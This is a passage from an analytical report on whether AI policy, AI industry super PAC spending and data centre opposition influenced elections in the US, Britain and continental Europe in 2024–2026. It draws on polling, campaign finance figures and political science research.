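| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | 11 of 11 targets lost (100%) | 10 of the 11 were bets against Republicans |
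| Alliance for a Better Future | – | None of 4 Senate races |

The three races that Leading the Future lost were Graham's, Buckhout's and Aaron Flint's in Montana. Gage calls these its only competitive general election races, but also mentions a win outside the safe seats by a Democrat it backed, Jared Moskowitz in Florida's 25th district. Moskowitz beat Scott Singer, whom Public First had supported. Public First's row leaves out Scott Wiener in San Francisco, because his opponent was also a Democrat.

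Some candidates count as successes in the primaries but failures in the general election. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost to the Democratic incumbent in November, even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their favour. Buckhout also won a primary and then lost in November.

These rates also can't separate a group's influence from the effect of its candidates' parties. Someone who predicted that the Democrats would win and the Republicans would lose would have been right about 11 of the 12 bets behind the stricter counts for Leading the Future (including Florida) and Public First. The exception was Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator from Nebraska, whose main opponent was an independent. The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together calls for the same caution, as Gage acknowledges. They attacked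 mostly Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats. Their records also overlap, since both groups counted Jon Husted of Ohio.

The money may still have helped in the primaries, where a candidate's party can't explain the result. Sledge found that most of the $50.7 million went to primaries in which the outcome was in doubt, but the totals don't show how many of the winners would have won anyway. In separate Illinois districts, Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won.

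### Do the advertisements change votes?

Experiments suggest that late advertising in a general election persuades few people. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and put the best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate at zero. However, most of the experiments tested visits, telephone calls and post, while super PACs mainly buy television and online video advertising.

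Television advertising seems to do somewhat better. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) compared neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising because they were in different broadcasting areas. They found that advertising moved votes, and moved far more in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Voters know less about candidates for lower offices, so they can learn something new from an advertisement.

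Money is also likely to matter more in primaries, where party labels don't settle the choice and where Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people. Fairshake's 2026 results fit this pattern, with wins in one of its four competitive general election races and nine of the 14 other competitive contests on White's list. With so few races, luck could account for much of the difference.

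Ohio's Senate race shows that heavy spending may achieve little in a general election. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, more than 12 times what Leading the Future spent on Graham, and Brown won by about five points. His margin might have been a couple of points larger without that spending. Most Ohioans had already voted for or against him several times, so they had little to learn about him from advertisements.

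The AI networks spent too little in competitive November races for the results to be a good test of whether their advertisements persuaded voters. Their record also depended partly on how well Republicans did that year, so it doesn't prove that voters either punished the AI industry or approved of it. Because the advertisements were mostly about Trump and other subjects, one that did win a seat would be evidence that money can influence an election without showing that AI had become a reason for anyone's vote.

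### Do they frighten politicians?

Leading the Future could fail to change many votes and still get what it wants, if enough legislators decide that regulating AI isn't worth the trouble. A legislator who thinks about this coldly might multiply two numbers:

expected cost of supporting AI rules = chance of an attack × votes lost if it comes

The chance of being attacked by Leading the Future was small in 2026. Public First took sides in 14 congressional races, and Leading the Future ran a large negative campaign in only one of them. If such a campaign takes four points off a candidate's lead, the expected loss was about 0.3 points for someone prominent enough to attract Public First's support, and smaller for a legislator who only votes for a bill. The author of a strict law has more reason to worry, but Leading the Future did not attack Wiener, who had also written one.

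Politicians may not think about it so coldly, because losing office can end their careers. Many would give up a bill they only half care about to avoid even a small risk of defeat.

Public First made the threat of attack spending less frightening by promising to help its targets. Fairshake met no comparable opposition in 2024, because no wealthy group was ready to defend politicians who wanted strict rules on cryptocurrency. In 2026, according to figures Gage takes from Transformer's tracker, groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million, while Leading the Future spent $27.9 million. White gives a higher figure for Leading the Future, $37.6 million, but that is still less than those groups spent.

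Some evidence suggests that the threat didn't work. Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them, and Republicans in Congress had tried several times to override state laws and failed. Sledge noticed general-election candidates competing to look more supportive of regulation. But Carson raises money for the pro-regulation side, and alarm about powerful new models was growing at the same time, so there could have been even more bills without Leading the Future.

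The spending on safe candidates has a separate purpose, which Sledge told The Intercept "may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a law. Experimental evidence supports the idea that donors get more access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman described an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, identifying the attendees either as local campaign donors or simply as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. The experiment didn't test whether donations change votes, but a group that spends half a million dollars on a member of Congress can probably expect to get meetings.

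### How the donors judged the results

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which is the best-known verdict from inside the industry. It carries some weight because OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to the effort Altman was criticising. However, Altman spoke before the votes were counted and had a reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign. Carson claimed, in a press report that Encode reposted, that pressure from Public First had already pushed OpenAI away from Leading the Future.

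Carson called Bores's defeat tactical and the race a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group's organisers also credited the industry's attacks for the surge in donations. The total is evidence of donors' commitment, but not of whether voters share it. The network also had a reason to measure success by something other than the result, since it had spent most of its campaign money on a losing candidate.

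Leading the Future has said that "2028 will show who actually cares". It finished 2026 with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

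## AI in British election campaigns

In the July 2024 general election campaign, Labour promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models. Britain had no AI super PACs to support or oppose the promise. Labour won, but by December 2026 it had not introduced the law. No large party has made this a main criticism of Labour, and there is no good evidence that AI in any form has decided the result in any British seat.

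### The manifestos of 2024

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, had more reason than any other party leader to campaign on AI risk. In November 2023 he hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. His party presented this mainly as a national success. Payment Expert's *Conservative manifesto* (2024) quotes a passage in which the Conservatives compared AI with the steam engine and electricity and said Britain was "already leading global work on AI safety". The party did not promise an AI law. Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) reports that it promised to continue investing more than £1.5 billion in large computing clusters, partly for research into safe use, and to double AI and digital expertise in the civil service.

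Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported. The pledge shares a 35-word sentence with a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, in a document of more than 130 pages. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* notes that the party had earlier planned to give companies' voluntary safety commitments legal force and make developers release their safety data. The manifesto included neither detail, so almost any law on powerful models would have fulfilled the pledge.

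| Party | Rules for AI | Other AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | No new law | Computing clusters; more AI in public services |
| Labour | Binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models | Fewer planning barriers to data centres; a National Data Library |
| Liberal Democrat | One framework covering the whole economy | International standards for assessing AI risk |
| Green | A precautionary approach, in line with Europe | Protection for artists' work and for employees |
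| Reform UK | No plan to regulate AI | – |

The Scottish National Party fought the election mainly on independence and public spending, and AI was marginal to its campaign.

Raconteur's *Election 2024* (2024) judged that the major parties had discussed AI, data centres and cybersecurity "at length", which was generous, at least on AI. Trade unions published a draft bill in April 2024 to protect workers from harmful uses of AI, but Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* found that Labour's manifesto did not explicitly mention legislating on the subject. Labour probably didn't expect AI at work to win many votes, since it left out such a commitment even though the unions help to fund the party.

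AI barely featured in the televised debates. In their two head-to-head debates, Sunak and the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, argued mainly about tax, immigration and public services. Sunak had interviewed Elon Musk about AI on stage seven months earlier, but in the debates he spent much of his time attacking Labour's tax plans. Some commentary on AI that summer concerned its use as a campaign tool. The law firm Mishcon de Reya mentioned fears of a "deepfake election" before discussing what the parties would do about the technology.

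The manifestos offered voters a choice on AI regulation. Britain had no AI-specific law at the time, as CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024) explains, and voters who wanted one had a reason to prefer Labour to the Conservatives. But Labour's promise of a law can't have made much difference to who won, because those voters could also have chosen the Liberal Democrats or the Greens, and Labour began the campaign about 20 points ahead in the polls.

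### What happened to Labour's bill

In July 2024 the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, that it would seek suitable legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it did not list an AI bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would come in the next year. Early in 2025 ministers delayed it, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By the summer they were discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright and was at least a year away.

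Labour kept its promise on AI-made intimate images but not its promise of rules for the biggest AI developers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who has a seat in the cabinet, said in an October 2026 speech that he was proud to be the minister who had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Almost nobody defends such images, whereas rules for the biggest developers could cause a dispute with the US government. That probably explains the different outcomes better than any difference in how much voters cared.

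Pressure for an AI law grew in the autumn of 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) attributes this to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said AI companies were failing to act responsibly, and to reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Narayan told Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In his view, Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model.

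Breese quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains on copies of their material without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. People who fear advanced AI are mostly worried about American models, and British copyright law does little to stop a company training one in California.

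About a week after the conference remarks became news, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government then added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Parliament passes it, the clause could deliver part of what Labour promised in 2024. Smith says the government tabled the clause quietly, which may suggest that ministers did not expect it to win votes.

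Burnham spoke much more forcefully about the danger. On 30 November he warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, including independent checks on developers. It also sets out a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would lead, but no AI bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government wanted an international agreement first.

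His business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December and rejected a new law on frontier AI. His main reason, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, was that companies might respond by withholding their newest models from Britain. Officials also feared that a regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American systems. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union has had an AI law since 2024 without losing all access to American models, which weakens Reynolds's argument, though the EU is a far bigger market for a company to give up.

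Neither man was arguing about votes. Two and a half years after Labour promised to legislate, Reynolds could refuse to do so without facing a revolt among the party's supporters.

### Who complained about the delay

The most detailed complaint came from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, the government has no legal power to get access to models, and developers have no general duty to report serious incidents. The committee also wants a power to stop dangerous development. It has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, but none from Reform UK or the Greens. Its membership suggests that stricter rules have some support in the three parties represented, but doesn't commit any of their leaders.

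Journalists have criticised the government too. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026), the political editor of Zeteo UK said "Principles are not laws" after Burnham announced his guardrails. On the left, Methven called the future of AI a political question and Reynolds's answer poor in *Who’ll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?* (2026). He wrote that alarm was growing, including among MPs who had urged Burnham in September to block artificial superintelligence.

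ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, has done much of the organising. Its staff brief MPs and peers individually and help constituents write to their MPs. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had backed its call for regulation. That is impressive for a small group, but it is better evidence of persuasion than of electoral pressure. Peers are not elected, and an MP can sign a statement after a convincing briefing even if no constituent has mentioned AI.

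Public opinion also supports ControlAI's position. In a poll it commissioned in January 2025, 87% of Britons supported a law requiring AI developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Few policies are that popular, but respondents weren't asked whether they would change their vote to get it.

Musicians, writers and other artists have probably been the best-organised group with a grievance about AI. In 2024 the government proposed to let companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. Artists campaigned against this, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted with them during 2025. In October 2026 Narayan still described the existing copyright position as an obstacle to AI developers, so the companies had not got the change they wanted. The artists delayed the policy without winning a seat or an election on it, and their complaint was about payment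 and consent rather than the danger of advanced AI.

### How much AI mattered to British voters

Every month the polling company Ipsos asks roughly 1,000 British adults to name the most important issue facing the country, then any other important issues. In 2023 and 2024 the leading answers were the economy, inflation, the National Health Service and immigration, with AI always far behind.

In Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), fewer than 0.5% of people named "AI / Technology" as the most important issue. Only 2%, or about 20 people, mentioned it at all, the same share as for council tax and mental health. The share was this low even though respondents gave nearly three answers each on average, more than twice as many as Gallup gets in the United States, and so had more opportunities than Americans to mention AI.

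| Ipsos survey | Leading issues | AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Immigration 41%, economy 34% | 2% |
| July 2026 | Immigration 43%, economy 30% | Outside the top eleven, which ended at 11% |
| November 2026 | Immigration 37%, inflation 37% | Outside the top five, which ended at 17% |

The later rows set only an upper limit on mentions of AI. Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) came out after the alarming autumn but before Burnham's speech, and AI could have risen well above 2% without reaching the top five. Answers can change quickly. Concern about inflation rose seven points in that one month, and Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026) shows mentions of crime reaching a five-year high of 25% in August 2024, when there were riots across England.

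Polls that ask people to choose from a list of issues add little, because the lists usually leave AI out. YouGov's *The most important issues facing the country* lets people tick up to three subjects each week, but AI wasn't one of the choices in 2023 and 2024, so someone who worried most about AI could only tick something else or "none of these". In an official survey that also offers a list, ONS (2026) found that the cost of living, the NHS and the economy had been the most common choices since October 2022. When YouGov (2026) asked people to say in their own words what the government's top priority for 2026 should be, immigration came first with 23% and the cost of living second with 16%.

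Anxiety about technology in Britain reached a record in September 2026, according to Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026). A month later, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people worried particularly about privacy and trust, though half used AI every week.

Immigration divides voters by party. In July 2026, 78% of Reform UK's supporters named it as an issue, against 25% of Labour's and 9% of the Greens'. A party leader can build a campaign on a difference like that. Around 2% of voters name AI, so even a complete split between the parties would be too small to detect in a poll of 1,000 people.

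### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Reform UK was the main winner of the English local elections in May 2025, taking control of ten councils. On the same day it won a parliamentary by-election in Runcorn and Helsby from Labour by six votes. Labour would have kept the seat if four Reform voters had switched to it. If 2% of the roughly 33,000 people who voted thought AI was an important issue, there were about 650 such voters. But the candidates were not arguing over AI, so it gave those voters little reason to choose one over another. The Caerphilly by-election for the Welsh parliament that October became a contest between Reform and the Welsh nationalists of Plaid Cymru, also mostly over issues other than AI.

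In May 2026 Scotland and Wales elected their parliaments, and many English councils also held elections. The parliament in London holds most of the powers needed to regulate AI models, but the Scottish and Welsh governments control planning. By then the British government had named AI growth zones in both countries, where it offers data centre developers faster planning decisions and help with getting electricity. The elections gave opponents of the zones an early chance to punish politicians for them, but the issue is not known to have decided any seat. The timing was also bad for an environmental campaign, as Ipsos had in April recorded the lowest level of concern about pollution and climate change in nearly ten years, at 5%.

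### Data centres without a ballot

Data centres are unpopular in Britain as well as in the United States. Ipsos' *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026) found that 53% of Britons opposed a local data centre and 16% supported one. In the American exit poll that month, opposition was 76%, but the two figures may not be comparable because nearly a third of Britons took neither side, an option American voters may not have had.

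British opponents have fewer ways of turning their dislike into votes. Councillors decide planning applications, and ministers can overrule them. Towns don't hold binding referendums on the applications. At Iver in Buckinghamshire, the council refused a large data centre, but ministers approved it in July 2025, two months after the council elections. Campaigners went to court, and the government later conceded that granting permission had been a mistake. At Potters Bar, north of London, residents fought a plan to build on farmland, but the local council, elected in 2023 for four years, approved it in January 2025. Angry residents in both places therefore had no early chance to vote out their councillors, although in Iver the council had sided with them.

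Electricity bills, the strongest argument against data centres in American campaigns, are also harder to use in local British campaigns. Great Britain has a single wholesale electricity price, and in 2025 the government decided against replacing it with regional prices. A data centre in Hertfordshire can add to the demand that everyone pays for, but it doesn't make electricity noticeably more expensive in Hertfordshire than elsewhere. While an American candidate can blame a local data centre for a local price increase, a British candidate would have to blame data centres in general, and voters have many other explanations for high bills.

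Labour was also open about wanting more data centres, and promised in 2024 to remove planning barriers to them. While in government, the Conservatives had sought the same investment, which left them badly placed to exploit local anger. The Greens and independent candidates are freer to do so, and they don't need many votes to win a council ward. So far their opposition has had more effect in planning meetings and courts than in elections.

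## AI in European Union and national campaigns on the continent

The European Union completed its AI Act about two weeks before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Parliament had passed the act in March by 523 votes to 46, and the member states gave their final approval on 21 May. The act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts duties on companies that make high-risk systems or the most powerful general-purpose models. Politicians could therefore campaign for or against a new law, but there is little sign that voters wanted to hear about it.

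### The European Parliament election of June 2024

Most national parties belong to a European party, an alliance that writes a shared manifesto. None of the manifesto titles listed by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, mentions technology. They include "a safe and good home for the people" (the centre-right European People's Party) and "Courage to change" (the Greens).

The parties wrote about AI mostly in line with their existing positions. *European Political Parties set out their digital priorities for 2024-2029*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the European People's Party stressed innovation because China and the United States were advancing in technology. The Socialists were more concerned with how employers use AI, and the Greens with mass surveillance by facial recognition. The groups behind all three parties had voted for the AI Act, so a voter who wanted AI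 regulated could have supported any of them.

The manifestos vary so much in length that counting mentions of AI would be a poor way to compare the parties. The Greens' manifesto had 20,211 words and the European Conservatives and Reformists' had 2,013, according to the Jacques Delors Institute (2024). The far-right Identity and Democracy party published no manifesto. Few voters read any of these texts, since ballot papers usually list national parties.

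The best evidence on why people voted comes from Eurobarometer, the EU's series of opinion surveys. Interviewers questioned 26,349 people between 13 June and 8 July 2024, nearly all face to face, according to the Cypriot factsheet, Eurobarometer's *Έρευνα της ΕΕ μετά τις εκλογές του 2024* (2024). They asked voters which topics had encouraged them to vote and allowed several answers.

| Topic | % of voters |
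|---|---|
| Rising prices and the cost of living | 42 |
| The economic situation | 41 |
| The international situation | 34 |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 32 |
| Migration and asylum | 28 |
| EU defence and security | 28 |
| The environment and climate change | 28 |
| Gender equality | 7 |
| Digitalisation of the economy and society | 6 |

The first seven rows come from Eurobarometer's *EU Post-Electoral Survey 2024* (2024). The last two, the lowest figures in the survey, come from Dell'Anna's *Cost of living crisis main concern for European election voters, report says* (2024). The seven leading answers alone add up to 233%, so the average voter chose more than two topics, but only about one in seventeen chose digitalisation.

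AI wasn't on the list, and digitalisation is an imperfect substitute. Respondents could take it to mean online tax returns as readily as dangerous machines, and someone who feared AI-made propaganda might have chosen democracy instead, so more than 6% may have had AI in mind. But digitalisation came last again, at 8%, when Eurobarometer asked what the new Parliament should give priority to.

The AI Act also doesn't seem to have made or ended the career of any politician closely involved with it. Of the two members who steered it through Parliament, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei won re-election and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache didn't stand. The Pirate parties, which campaign on privacy and digital rights, fell from four seats to one. They have positions on many other subjects, and most of the loss was in Czechia, but a large number of voters worried about technology would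 surely have helped them.

### Germany and the Netherlands in 2025

Germans voted on 23 February 2025, after a campaign about migration, a stagnant economy and the war in Ukraine. The centre-right CDU/CSU promised a separate digital ministry and lighter rules for companies. The Social Democrats wanted employees to have a say when firms introduce AI, and the Greens wanted open-source software that would make Germany less dependent on foreign suppliers. The liberal FDP, the party keenest on deregulating technology, won 4.3% and lost all its seats. Its AI policy was probably not the reason, since the party had just left an unpopular governing coalition on bitter terms.

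AI and technology policy played a small part in the German campaign, even though world leaders, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, met in Paris for an AI summit less than two weeks before the vote. US Vice-President JD Vance told them that too much regulation could kill the industry. A few days later, he gave a speech in Munich criticising mainstream parties for refusing to work with the far right. German politicians argued about the Munich speech for the rest of the campaign and mostly didn't discuss the Paris summit. The new government nevertheless changed AI and technology policy after the election, including by creating the digital ministry.

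The Dutch election of October 2025 is a better test of whether any substantial group of voters puts AI first. About 70,000 votes were enough for a seat, and 27 parties took part. The Party for the Animals won three seats, which shows that a single-cause party can survive in this system. None of the 27 parties was devoted to AI risk, and the Dutch Pirate Party won no seats. Dutch parties are easy to start, so someone would probably have founded an AI party if 70,000 voters had wanted one, though it is possible that this demand went unmet.

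Several of the larger Dutch parties, including D66 and the alliance of GroenLinks and Labour, wanted the government to rely less on American cloud companies. Support for sovereignty, meaning control over one's own technology, had spread across much of parliament, so the issue didn't give voters much of a choice. D66 came first after a campaign better known for its promise to build ten new cities in a country short of housing.

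The Netherlands had already had a far more serious political crisis over automated decisions. The tax authority used a self-learning risk model to select childcare benefit claims for checking, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families, many with foreign backgrounds, of fraud. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but his party won the election again two months later. Pieter Omtzigt, an MP who had helped expose the scandal, founded a new party that promised better government. It won 20 seats in 2023 and lost them all in 2025. Despite its political effects, the scandal did not make algorithms a lasting reason for people's votes.

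Hungary's campaign before its election in April 2026 was also better known for AI-made videos than for any dispute over AI policy.

### France before the 2027 presidential election

Candidates have talked about AI more in France than in any other country on the continent. Linternaute's *Suppression de fonctionnaires, budget géant, écologie…* (2026) calls AI a major subject of the campaign for the spring 2027 presidential election. Bruno Retailleau, the candidate of the conservative Republicans, devotes 56 pages of his programme to it. The centrist former prime ministers Édouard Philippe and Gabriel Attal each give it a chapter. As of that article, the other main candidates had offered only occasional statements or a few specific measures.

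Politicians discussed AI at length in two televised debates. Eight were due to meet in Marseille on 25 September 2026 for a two-hour debate on jobs, health, education and technological sovereignty, according to NewsTele's *BFMTV diffusera « Le grand débat IA de la Présidentielle » vendredi* (2026). Five presidential candidates then met in Paris on 4 December, 134 days before the first round, according to RTL's *Débat sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

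Both debates took place at AI industry events, so they are better evidence of the organisers' interests than of voters'. At the first debate of the campaign, hosted by the employers' federation Medef in August, the seven candidates discussed public debt, pensions and the cost of labour (Nutarelli, *Dette, retraites, fiscalité… que retenir du premier débat des candidats*, 2026). *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), from the technology trade publication FW.MEDIA, remarked on how little attention AI got at that debate.

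In Marseille, the left wanted more regulation and the right wanted to let entrepreneurs get on with their work, according to *IA*, an article in the left-wing magazine *Regards*. The Socialist leader, Olivier Faure, came closest to addressing AI risk. He proposed an international scientific body modelled on the UN's climate panel, regular summits to set common rules, and an authority to assess the dangers of AI systems. Manuel Bompard, of the left-wing party France Unbowed, also called for international regulation and complained that France had stayed out of a UN working group of about twenty countries.

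Positions differed most sharply on the civil service. Those in the table come from *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) by LCP, the French parliament's television channel, except for Sarah Knafo's, which Regards reported from Marseille.

| Politician | What AI should mean for public employees |
|---|---|
| Sarah Knafo (Reconquête, far right) | Cut 800,000 posts |
| Bruno Retailleau (Republicans) | Free up 300,000 posts: move half to front-line work, and leave the other half unfilled as people retire |
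| Édouard Philippe (Horizons, centre-right) | Reorganise services such as the courts and reduce staff a little |
| Marine Le Pen (National Rally, far right) | Make staff more productive, without using AI as a reason for layoffs |
| Raphaël Glucksmann (Socialists and Place publique) | Keep the posts and use the time saved to serve people better |

France has about 5.8 million public employees, so Knafo's plan would remove roughly one in seven and Retailleau's about one in forty. Glucksmann complained that his rivals were pursuing "obsessions from before AI", and French conservatives were indeed promising to shrink the state long before ChatGPT existed. A voter who chooses Retailleau to get a smaller civil service may not care whether AI or something else makes it possible.

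Glucksmann adapted an older idea of his own, that AI and robots should help finance social security, which depends heavily on contributions from wages. If a company replaces ten employees with software, their contributions disappear even if its profits rise. Loupia (2026) reported in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* that the candidates disagreed over taxing the technology.

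All five speakers on stage in December wanted "sovereign" AI. Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026) reported that they disagreed over how to achieve it and what Europe's role should be. Regards had noted in Marseille that politicians could use the word for opposite purposes, one to welcome investment from American companies and another to end dependence on them. The word also made data centres easier to defend. Faure raised their environmental impact, but both the left-wing Bompard and the conservative Xavier Bertrand presented them as a matter of national independence. Few left-wing American candidates did so in 2026.

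Most French people see AI as a threat, though two in three use it, according to a June 2026 poll reported in Boursorama's *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois* (2026). American opinion is much the same, and in both countries these attitudes are a poor guide to how people will vote. There is still time for the issue to grow or fade. In OpinionWay's *Troisième vague* (2026), a mid-October survey of 978 registered voters, 45% weren't yet interested in the campaign at all. The figure was 65% among people with no preferred party, whom candidates most need to win over.

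### Votes that technology changes without anyone mentioning it

AI could also affect elections where no candidate talks about it. A translator in Lyon who loses half her clients to AI might fall behind on her rent and vote against the government. If a pollster asked why, she could truthfully say the cost of living, and neither her answer nor the candidates' programmes would show that AI had changed her vote.

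Such voters would be hard to pick out in Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study based on an open question asked in 107 countries. A median of 10% named work and employment, the second most common theme, and the complaints extended well beyond unemployment to job quality and stability.

Political scientists have studied whether industrial robots affect how people vote. The main study, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

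The obvious approach would be to compare people whose present jobs robots can do with people whose jobs they can't. But automation has already moved some people out of those jobs. A man who lost his place on an assembly line and now drives a delivery van would count as unexposed, although robots changed his life. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which jobs a person would probably have had before automation, given traits such as age and education. They combined this with a score for how easily machines can do each job and the speed at which the country was installing robots:

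exposure = (sum over all jobs of: chance of having held the job × how automatable it is) × pace of robot adoption

Suppose the van driver's background would once have given him a 50% chance of factory work, with an automatability score of 0.8, and a 50% chance of shop work, with a score of 0.2. His average score is 0.5. If his country doubles the pace at which it installs robots, his exposure doubles too, whatever he does for a living now. (These numbers are invented.)

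Anelli and colleagues found that people with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right. The link remained after they accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing social status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. Their measure also improves on regional comparisons, because robots can benefit some people and harm others in the same town, and a town average doesn't show these differences. An earlier version, *We Were the Robots* (2019), used district election results as well as individual votes, over a longer period and in 14 countries.

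A link that remains after these controls can still be small. If high exposure raised a person's chance of voting for the radical right by two percentage points, and a fifth of the electorate had high exposure, the radical right would gain 0.4 points nationally. That could decide a close race between two candidates, but it wouldn't explain why Germany's AfD doubled its vote to almost 21% in 2025. The researchers warned against reading their result that way, telling PsyPost they had documented one process among many.

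AI may well have a different effect from robots, which mainly replaced manual workers in factories, because much of AI's use is in offices. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), on the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, cites work by Felten, Raj and Seamans that measures how exposed each occupation is to AI. Their 2023 analysis of language models ranked telemarketers and university teachers among the most exposed. Teachers with doctorates are among the people least likely to vote for the radical right, and losing a contract may not change that. They might instead turn to a party that promises higher taxes on technology companies.

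How people react may also depend on whether anyone organises them. Stanig suspects that anger about automation helped the right partly because trade unions had declined. If he is correct, AI could have a different political effect among French civil servants, who still have active unions, than among freelance translators, who mostly don't. His co-author Colantone was more hopeful about the economics. He told Bocconi University that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, so they could help pay for redistribution. Glucksmann's plan for funding social security is based on much the same idea.

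Researchers could adapt the robot method to AI because countries are adopting it at very different speeds. About 28% of Danish firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, compared with 3% in Romania. Researchers would need data from several elections, and in most countries AI has had time to affect only one or two. They would also have to distinguish people who lost work to AI from people it made more productive, who are often in the same occupation.

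### Why the continent differs from the United States

Timing explains part of the difference. The European Parliament, German and Dutch elections all came a year or more before the American midterms of 2026. AI was also a minor subject in the 2024 US presidential election, so the US and Europe differed little that year. Of the main cases here, only France had a campaign that overlapped with the midterms. French politicians have talked about AI a great deal, but they have raised different issues from their American counterparts, and hostility to data centres has been much less prominent.

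Campaign spending limits could explain some of this. In 2022 a French presidential candidate could spend about €17 million in the first round, or €22.5 million in all if they reached the second. Total spending on American television advertisements mentioning data centres was many times that. Repetition on that scale can lead voters to connect data centres with their electricity bills. Paid online political advertising has also become scarcer in the EU because Google and Meta stopped carrying it there in autumn 2025, shortly before the Dutch vote.

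But Germany has no such cap and lets companies give parties as much as they like, yet AI had little place in its 2025 campaign. American evidence also weakens the argument, because the AI super PACs mostly advertised on other subjects, so their absence from Europe can't explain why European candidates said little about AI. And some of the clearest American votes against data centres were in small towns, where neither side needed much money.

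Voting systems don't explain how visible AI has been in European elections. Proportional representation might be expected to draw more attention to AI because it helps small parties, though larger parties could ignore them because they rarely govern alone. But France, which has had the most debate about AI, elects its president by majority in two rounds. Britain votes much as the United States does, yet AI has not become a major issue there.

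The AI Act offers a more convincing explanation. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so if a German candidate promised safety tests for powerful models, the national parliament couldn't easily deliver them alone. Voters may also feel that the EU has already dealt with the problem. An American candidate, by contrast, can blame Congress for the lack of a federal AI law.

Britain again does not fit the pattern, since it is outside the EU and few voters seem to have held Labour's lack of an AI law against the party. A European law also does not necessarily end a national argument. The EU agreed new asylum rules in spring 2024, and migration still dominated the German campaign. In France, the EU's digital rules have even helped the AI debate by giving the candidates something to disagree about.

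Europe has fewer of the enormous new data centres that have angered American towns, and France produces more electricity than it uses, mostly from nuclear power. But Europeans reacted much as Americans have when a large project threatened a small town. In Zeewolde, in the Netherlands, a local party that opposed a giant data centre planned by Meta won the council election in March 2022, and Meta dropped the project a few months later.

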